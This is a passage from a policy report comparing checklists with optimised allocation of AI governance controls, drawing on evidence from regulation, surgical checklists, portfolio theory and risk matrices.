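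Under that default, a company's costs can rise as its models improve. The models begin to pass tests that they once failed, so the results no longer show that the models are safe. The company must then either design harder tests or pay for safeguards, which can be much more expensive. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that one set of filters against dangerous requests added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run a model. For a model that costs $100 million a year to run, that would add $23.7 million, far more than the benchmark bills in the previous section.

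A company has a strong financial incentive to find its model just below a threshold, and it usually runs the tests itself. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to bring in independent evaluators for their riskiest models. But companies are exempt if they search early and can't find qualified ones, so the shortage of evaluators weakens this check where it would be most useful.

Experts set the thresholds by judging when a capability becomes dangerous, not by calculating expected loss. Those judgements may well be good, and a fixed threshold is harder to dispute just before a launch than an estimate would be. The thresholds also don't account for how many people will use the model.

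### Tiers and workload limits for organisations that use AI

Organisations that use AI usually sort it by how much a mistake could harm people. A US government memorandum of April 2025 requires federal agencies to identify "high-impact" uses, roughly those where the AI's output is the main basis for decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test these uses before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them and provide human oversight, though officials can waive these requirements for a particular system. Other uses face much lighter requirements.

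*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* takes a different approach. In this report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort systems of several AI agents by who controls them:

- One organisation controls every agent, as in an insurer's internal claims system.
- Several organisations run agents under agreed rules, as in a shared marketplace.
- Agents deal with strangers on the open internet, where nobody is in charge.

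In the framework Reid and colleagues propose, an organisation finds its tier, then looks up which controls it can apply itself. This could keep it from spending money on controls that can't work. For example, an insurer can't inspect a stranger's AI agent however much it spends. Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry, but they don't report whether anyone uses the framework.

They also warn that human oversight can become saturated. The simulations of tired reviewers suggest the same, though few organisations publish a limit on how many AI outputs one person may check. Medicine has an older example of such a limit in the US rules that allow a laboratory technician to examine at most 100 slides for signs of cancer in 24 hours. A supervisor must set a lower limit for anyone who needs it, and the maximum must not become a target. A slide counts as half if the technician views only the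 areas that imaging software picks out.

A limit like this protects the quality of each review, but the organization must still decide what to do with the rest of the work. In the earlier bank example, a cap that kept every review thorough would leave 150 loan decisions a week unread. The bank would have to hold those back, hire more reviewers or make sure the ones it skips are the least risky.

The EU will create a similar queue for its regulators. From December 2027, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it, and send the results to a national authority. The Commission plans to turn its template for these assessments into an automated tool, according to Uuk's November newsletter. The tool will make the assessments quicker to write, but it may not reduce the time regulators need to read them.

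### Judging these cases without a control group

No one has compared similar employers, developers or agencies under different ways of allocating checks, so none of these cases can show how much harm an approach prevented. They can still show whether an approach detects the problems it is meant to find. The New York findings are fairly strong evidence that a lack of complaints doesn't reliably indicate compliance when the people affected can't see the violation. Complaints would probably work better for chatbots that fail to identify themselves as AI, because at least some users would notice.

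The evidence on tiers is weaker. The AI Office's extra questions and the developers' deep dives show that tiers shift effort towards the most capable models, but it is an assumption that those models account for most of the expected loss. A widely used recruitment system with a modest fault could harm more people this year than an advanced model under close supervision, and the EU has postponed its rules for such recruitment systems.

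None of these regulators has disclosed using a numerical risk score to decide whom to check, a method that US environmental inspectors have tested. The AI Office has little need for one because its staff can get to know all of the roughly 30 companies it covers. New York City has thousands of employers but almost no inspection results from which to build a score.

The city could start by checking 100 randomly chosen employers a year. If it had the power to see what software they use, it could estimate the share that break the law to within about 10 percentage points. The results would give it a baseline for judging its complaint system and the first data for building a score.

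## Optimised allocation compared with checklists

New York City's hiring law also shows how a legal duty becomes an item on a checklist.

- **The duty:** an employer's automated hiring tool needs an independent bias audit every year.
- **The test:** the auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the share of the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30 per cent of men and 15 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.5.
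- **The evidence:** the employer publishes a summary with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants and the ratios.
- **The check:** an inspector looks for the summary, reads the date and confirms that the figures are there.

The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 complies just as one with a ratio of 1 does, although US federal guidelines treat anything below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The published figure might still help a rejected applicant sue under another law.

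Other AI standards leave more to judgement. NIST's framework directs users to prioritise risks. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires an organisation to rank its risks for treatment and to justify leaving out any control on the standard's own list. So neither is a pure checklist. But it is much easier for an auditor to confirm that a ranking exists than that it is right, so an organisation can end up treating the ranking as another checklist item.

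### What a list can check

A checklist is good at exposing missing information that a reader could easily overlook. *Audit Cards* proposes a checklist of what a report on an AI evaluation should disclose, and scores 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 against it. Each of nine items gets 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the evaluators tested, but only 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid.

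The scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the work. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it could get full marks for the item on review. This is reasonable for a study of reporting, but a regulator that used such scores to measure safety would reward good reporting even when the work was poor.

Averaging the scores also gives every item the same weight. A report by Apollo Research averaged 1.22 despite scoring zero on who the evaluators were, what access they had and how they were selected and paid. OpenAI's report on its o1 model averaged 0.89 but gave a little information on everything except selection and pay. Readers can't tell from the averages which report is more useful, because that depends on which items matter most to them.

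Checklists also provide no way to judge when further spending stops being worthwhile. A company that has ticked every box has no reason to continue, even if another hour of red teaming would prevent a great deal of harm. A checklist can also require controls that aren't worth the money, such as documentation in the six-control example, which cost more than it saved once the other five controls were in place.

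### Checklists in surgery

Surgery has some of the best evidence on whether checklists reduce harm. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) describes a 19-item list introduced at eight hospitals in eight countries. Before the first cut, for example, the team confirms aloud who the patient is, what the operation is and whether the patient has had any necessary antibiotics.

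| | Before the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Patients with complications | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Patients who received all six of the safety steps measured | 34.2% | 56.7% |

The last row is strong evidence for using checklists. Without a checklist, trained teams left out at least one of six basic steps for nearly two-thirds of patients.

The fall in deaths is harder to interpret because the study had no comparison group, so the hospitals might have improved anyway, and the staff knew about the study. The extra safety steps also look too few to explain the whole improvement. Complications fell by 4 per 100 patients, while about 22 more patients per 100 received all six steps. If those 22 accounted for the whole fall, nearly a fifth of them would have avoided a complication, although only 11 per cent of all patients had one before. Better teamwork, chance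 or steps that the researchers didn't measure could account for the rest.

Ontario provided a much larger test when it made hospitals report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared about 109,000 operations before hospitals adopted the checklists with 106,000 afterwards, at 101 hospitals. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

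An effect as large as the one at the eight hospitals is therefore very unlikely in Ontario, but a smaller one is still possible. The plausible range for the change in the odds of death is from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. If the fall of 0.06 percentage points was real and the checklists caused it, they prevented about 64 deaths in the 106,000 operations, which is a large benefit for a few minutes of conversation per operation.

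Ontario's hospitals reported using the surgical checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* covers an editorial by the patient-safety expert Lucian Leape, who doubted such figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with a completed checklist, but this comparison is weak because staff may skip the checklist for the patients in most danger.

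Even real compliance with a checklist may not be enough. *Outcomes of implementing a coaching-based WHO Safe Childbirth Checklist program in India* reports a randomised trial in 60 pairs of birth facilities, where one facility in each pair received coaching. After two months, observers saw staff carry out 73 per cent of 18 essential practices at the coached facilities and 42 per cent at the others. Yet the share of births followed by a death or a serious complication for the mother was almost the same, at 15.1 per cent in the coached group and 15.3 per cent in the other. Perhaps the facilities lacked skills or equipment that a checklist can't supply, or perhaps the practices that improved weren't the ones that save lives.

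In *Safety of surgery*, González Mariño (2024) assessed three meta-analyses of the surgical checklist. All three linked it to fewer deaths and complications, but González Mariño rated confidence in them as critically low, and most of the underlying studies were observational.

All of these studies compared using a checklist with not using one, so they can't show how a checklist would perform against an optimised allocation. They suggest that a checklist works best when the people doing the work use it at the moment it matters. A surgical team reads its checklist aloud minutes before cutting, whereas a compliance officer who fills in an AI checklist after a launch is more like an Ontario hospital reporting its percentage to the ministry.

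### When equal shares do as well

Optimisation has a disappointing record in finance, even though far more data is available there than in AI governance. The standard method estimates each investment's average return and how the returns move together, then calculates the mix with the best balance of return and risk. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) tested 14 versions of this method on seven datasets and found that none consistently beat dividing the money equally.

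Optimisation works badly with poor estimates because it puts the most money where the estimated return is highest, and the highest estimates tend to be too high. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the standard optimisation method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to outperform dividing money equally among 25 investments.

The same can happen with controls. Suppose a regulator divides 100 audit-days between two industries, and the harm prevented in each industry is a fixed dollar amount for that industry multiplied by the square root of the days spent there. The regulator prevents the most harm by dividing the days in proportion to the squares of those amounts. In the table, each wrong pair of estimates puts the first industry's amount $30,000 too low and the second's $30,000 too high.

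| True amounts | Estimated amounts | Harm prevented by equal division | Harm prevented by following the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110,000 and $90,000 | Correct | $1.414m | $1.421m |
| $110,000 and $90,000 | $80,000 and $120,000 | $1.414m | $1.359m |
| $150,000 and $50,000 | Correct | $1.414m | $1.581m |
| $150,000 and $50,000 | $120,000 and $80,000 | $1.414m | $1.525m |

Even bad estimates work better than an equal division when the industries are very different, but when the industries are similar, perfect estimates gain almost nothing and bad ones make the results considerably worse. Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey experiment, where learning which questions were difficult helped only when there were enough labels and the differences were large enough.

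AI controls may well differ more than investments do. Investors buy bargains until their prices rise, which shrinks the differences between investments, but nothing similar narrows the gap between a useless audit and an excellent one. The finance result is therefore a reason for caution when data are weak, not evidence that optimisation never works. It doesn't directly support checklists either, because someone still has to choose the 25 investments before dividing money equally among them, and a checklist doesn't usually divide effort equally among its items.

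Later researchers have used methods that estimate only the risk of each investment, because errors in estimated returns worsen the results most. A regulator can sometimes do something similar by leaving out whatever it knows least about. For example, if two controls have the same price and reduce the same loss, it can compare them without estimating the size of that loss.

### How risk matrices misrank risks

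Organisations without good estimates often use a risk matrix, a grid that combines a score for likelihood with a score for impact. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) combines a list of questions with a matrix of this kind. Teams score each risk from 1 to 5 on both scales and multiply the scores. For financial losses, the bands are:

| Score | Likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
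| 1 | Under 5% | Under £10,000 |
| 2 | 5–20% | £10,000–£50,000 |
| 3 | 20–50% | £50,000–£200,000 |
| 4 | 50–80% | £200,000–£1m |
| 5 | Over 80% | Over £1m |

Multiplying likelihood by impact ratings gives a 25 per cent chance of losing £60,000 a score of 3 × 3 = 9, and a 15 per cent chance of losing £800,000 a score of 2 × 4 = 8. The first risk ranks higher, although its expected loss is £15,000 and the second's is £120,000.

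The scores are only ranks, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists arithmetic on ranks as one of the faults of these matrices. In the toolkit, moving from the middle of band 2 to the middle of band 4 on both scales multiplies the expected loss by about 100, while the score rises only from 4 to 16.

The scoring underrates rare disasters most. A 4 per cent chance of losing £100 million scores 1 × 5 = 5, while a 30 per cent chance of losing £20,000 scores 6, although the expected losses are £4 million and £6,000 respectively. A sensible team would notice such an extreme case, and the toolkit recommends expert judgement, but a team with 200 risks in a spreadsheet might simply sort them by score.

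Better bands can reduce these errors but can't eliminate them. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a matrix can give a higher rating to a smaller risk. A blog post, Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), goes through the argument step by step. On a grid with impact along the bottom and probability up the side, both running from 0 to 1, risks of equal size lie on a curve where probability × impact is constant. The curve slopes downwards because a more severe harm must be less likely for the expected loss to stay the same. The borders between cells are horizontal or vertical, so the curve can't follow them and cuts through cells on both sides.

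Suppose the matrix is red where probability and impact are both above 0.5, and green where probability is above 0.5 but impact is below it. Two risks close to the border show the problem:

- Green: 0.95 × 0.49 = 0.47
- Red: 0.55 × 0.51 = 0.28

The green risk is larger. The same thing happens at any border between a red cell and a green one, so if every red risk has to be larger than every green risk, the matrix needs at least one other colour between the red and green cells.

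Cox adds two more conditions. A small rise in probability and impact must not move a risk straight from green to red, and cells that contain equally large risks should have the same colour, at least at the extremes. For a three-by-three matrix with three colours, only one pattern meets all the conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right corner is red and the other cells are yellow.

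The bottom row contains the least likely harms, however severe, so the only 3 × 3 matrix that meets Cox's conditions puts every rare catastrophe in its lowest category. The cell for rare catastrophes also covers severe harms with almost no chance of happening, so both get the same rating.

A risk matrix can do worse than tossing a coin. Suppose probability and impact always add up to 0.75, so that more severe harms are less likely. A two-by-two matrix divided at 0.5 gives a medium rating to a harm with a probability of 0.2 and an impact of 0.55, and a low rating to one with 0.375 for both. The medium harm has an expected loss of 0.11 and the low one 0.14. The same reversal occurs whenever the matrix rates one harm of this kind medium and another low.

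Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem among 12 infections that can spread through donated blood. The more severe infections were generally rarer, as in Cox's argument, yet the matrix didn't place any real infection in a higher category than a larger risk. It misranked risks only when they added invented infections. This result is somewhat reassuring, but they had rated severity using the matrix's own categories, which made agreement more likely. The lowest category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000.

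Matrices are also hard to read. The Winton Centre's *The Risk Matrix* describes a study in which a redesigned matrix, with larger cells for larger risks, helped members of the public compare risks. However, they still answered only 11 of 18 questions correctly.

A team that uses the UK toolkit could avoid much of this with little extra work. It already has to place each risk in a percentage band for likelihood and a band in pounds for loss, so it could multiply a rough likelihood by a rough loss instead of multiplying the scores. For losses above £1 million, it would have to estimate a specific amount. This would still only rank the risks. To choose a control, the team also needs to know what the control costs and how much of the risk it removes, which is why Cox warns against allocating resources by a matrix's categories.

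### Estimates that people can bend

A company can game a checklist by producing documents without doing the work behind them, and it can game an optimised allocation by changing the numbers used in the calculation. In the six-control example, a developer that dislikes audits could get the audit removed from the best set by arguing that its effectiveness is no higher than the 27 per cent threshold. The evidence on audits is so thin that this claim would be hard to disprove. Companies can also shape the data they report, so a regulator needs both a minimum standard of evidence and follow-up audits. These two measures address different failures in the simulations by Burnat and Davidson.

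Figures produced in good faith can also mislead. In that example, the best set scores 51.2 per cent and the runner-up 49.0 per cent. The decimal places make the choice look settled, although all the underlying effectiveness figures are estimates. Reporting the threshold next to the answer would help.

A checklist is also easier to dispute than a calculated risk score. A company that fails a checklist item can produce the missing document or argue that the item doesn't apply, but it may not know which facts produced a high score. The regulator has some reason to keep the formula secret, because companies that know it can adjust their behaviour to lower their scores. A reasonable compromise is to publish the factors and let companies correct their own data, while keeping audit dates secret. How much explanation a company deserves should also depend on the score's consequences, with a fine requiring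 more justification than a visit.

### Duties that lower average harm can't override

An optimiser that counts only total harm may leave some people with no protection. Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to draft 1,000 decisions a week, 900 for people who apply in English and 100 for people who apply in other languages. In both groups, one in 20 drafts contains an error. Reviewers have 100 hours a week and catch 80 per cent of the errors in the drafts they read. A review takes 10 minutes in English and 30 minutes in another language, which requires an interpreter.

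| | Fewest errors overall | Same share of each group |
|---|---|---|
| English applications reviewed | 600 of 900 | 450 of 900 |
| Other applications reviewed | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Errors corrected per week | 24 | 20 |

The first plan corrects more errors, but only by never checking anyone who applies in another language. If the law requires equal protection, the agency can't justify that plan by its lower error total. The duty belongs in the calculation as a constraint, like the limit on reviewers' hours. The calculation is still useful because it shows that meeting the duty means correcting four fewer errors a week, and that the agency would need more reviewers to make up the difference.

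Some duties already work this way. The EU's ban on social scoring applies no matter how much money a city could save by scoring people. The UK toolkit is less clear. Its questions have teams consider human rights, equality and data protection law "at a minimum", but it also includes an example scale of how much risk a department will accept. The scale runs from rejecting any AI project that may affect people's rights to accepting a high risk of affecting rights or discriminating unfairly if the project could bring exceptional benefits. These two parts are consistent only if the scale applies just to projects that already meet the legal minimum.

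Making everything a constraint would go too far. Many rights allow some balancing, and a regulator with 50 absolute duties but only enough staff for 30 still has to choose which to fulfil, without acknowledging that it is choosing.

### Strengths and weaknesses side by side

The table compares a typical checklist with a typical optimised allocation. A badly designed version of either could do much worse.

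| | Checklist | Optimised allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Data needs | Low for users, though the authors need evidence to choose good items | High: risk, cost, effectiveness and overlap for every control |
| Cost | Cheap to check, but may require work that achieves little | Expensive to set up, but can save a lot when controls differ widely |
| Gaming | Paperwork without real work behind it | Slanted estimates and reported data |
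| Fairness | Same demands on everyone, and a heavier burden on small organisations | More checks where predicted harm is higher, which can be hard to dispute and can neglect small groups |
| Rare harms | Can require a precaution without an agreed probability | Depends heavily on probabilities that nobody knows well |

A checklist can burden small organisations much more than large ones. A list that takes $50,000 of work to complete costs 5 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $1 million and 0.005 per cent for one with sales of $1 billion.

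Checklists have an advantage for rare harms. A regulator can require every developer of advanced models to have a tested plan for shutting a model down, even if experts' estimates of the odds of needing it differ by a factor of 100. But a checklist protects only against harms that its writers thought of, and it doesn't specify how much to spend on the plan.

### Combining the two

The simplest way to combine a checklist with optimisation is to make a short list of controls mandatory and optimise the use of the remaining money and staff. In the six-control example, the developer would choose the best set that includes the mandatory controls.

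| Mandatory controls | Best set that includes them | Expected loss left | Extra loss caused by the mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Audit, incident reporting, monitoring | $4.88m | $0 |
| Incident reporting | Audit, incident reporting, monitoring | $4.88m | $0 |
| Evaluations | Evaluations, incident reporting, red teaming | $5.10m | $0.22m |
| Audit and evaluations | Audit, evaluations | $5.25m | $0.37m |
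| Documentation | Documentation, incident reporting, monitoring, red teaming | $5.35m | $0.47m |

Requiring incident reporting costs nothing here because the developer would choose it anyway. Requiring documentation is expensive, at $0.47 million, but far less so than following the earlier list that began with documentation and the audit, which left $6.72 million. A legislator might still decide that documentation is worth the cost, perhaps because outsiders need the records to hold the developer to account. A developer that doesn't bear the harm itself might buy very little without a mandate.

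The fourth mandate uses the whole budget and all 36 staff-weeks, so there is nothing left to optimise. If the law also required incident reporting, the developer couldn't comply. When there are only a handful of controls, legislators can easily check before passing a law whether it requires more than organisations can do.

A second combination is a list of controls ranked by value. A regulator or industry body estimates which controls prevent the most harm per dollar, and each organisation works down the list, skipping any control that needs more money or staff than it has left. The estimates have to be made only once. If a good set of estimates cost $1 million, 1,000 organisations could share it for $1,000 each, while few could afford to produce their own. The surgical checklist works a little like this, since experts chose its 19 items from a larger body of guidance and surgical teams don't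 have to weigh the evidence themselves.

One order won't suit every organisation. Monitoring might come first for a customer-service chatbot that handles thousands of conversations an hour, while a hospital that uses AI for a few difficult diagnoses might do better to start with human review. A separate list for each main use would deal with the largest differences. Organisations could also depart from the order if they explain why, which would help the regulator see where its estimates are wrong.

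Any order of controls also goes out of date as AI systems and the ways people misuse them change. The UK toolkit recommends reassessing risks when developers update a model and after each trial release, with continuous monitoring once a service is live. That makes sense for a single system, but a list that thousands of organisations follow shouldn't change every time a model does, because adapting to each change takes time and money. A yearly revision, with an emergency procedure for serious incidents, seems more practical.

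The revision should remove items as well as add them. Officials have an incentive to keep everything, because they may be blamed if harm follows an item's removal but rarely hear complaints about an item that wastes a few hours. An item that nearly everyone passes deserves particular attention. It may have done its job, or its high pass rate may be like the 98 per cent compliance in Ontario. Spot checks of the actual work would help to tell which.

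If a new item isn't a basic legal protection, a regulator could gather better evidence about it by introducing it for a randomly chosen half of organisations a year before the rest and comparing the harm in the two groups. The Indian trial tested its coaching in a similar way.
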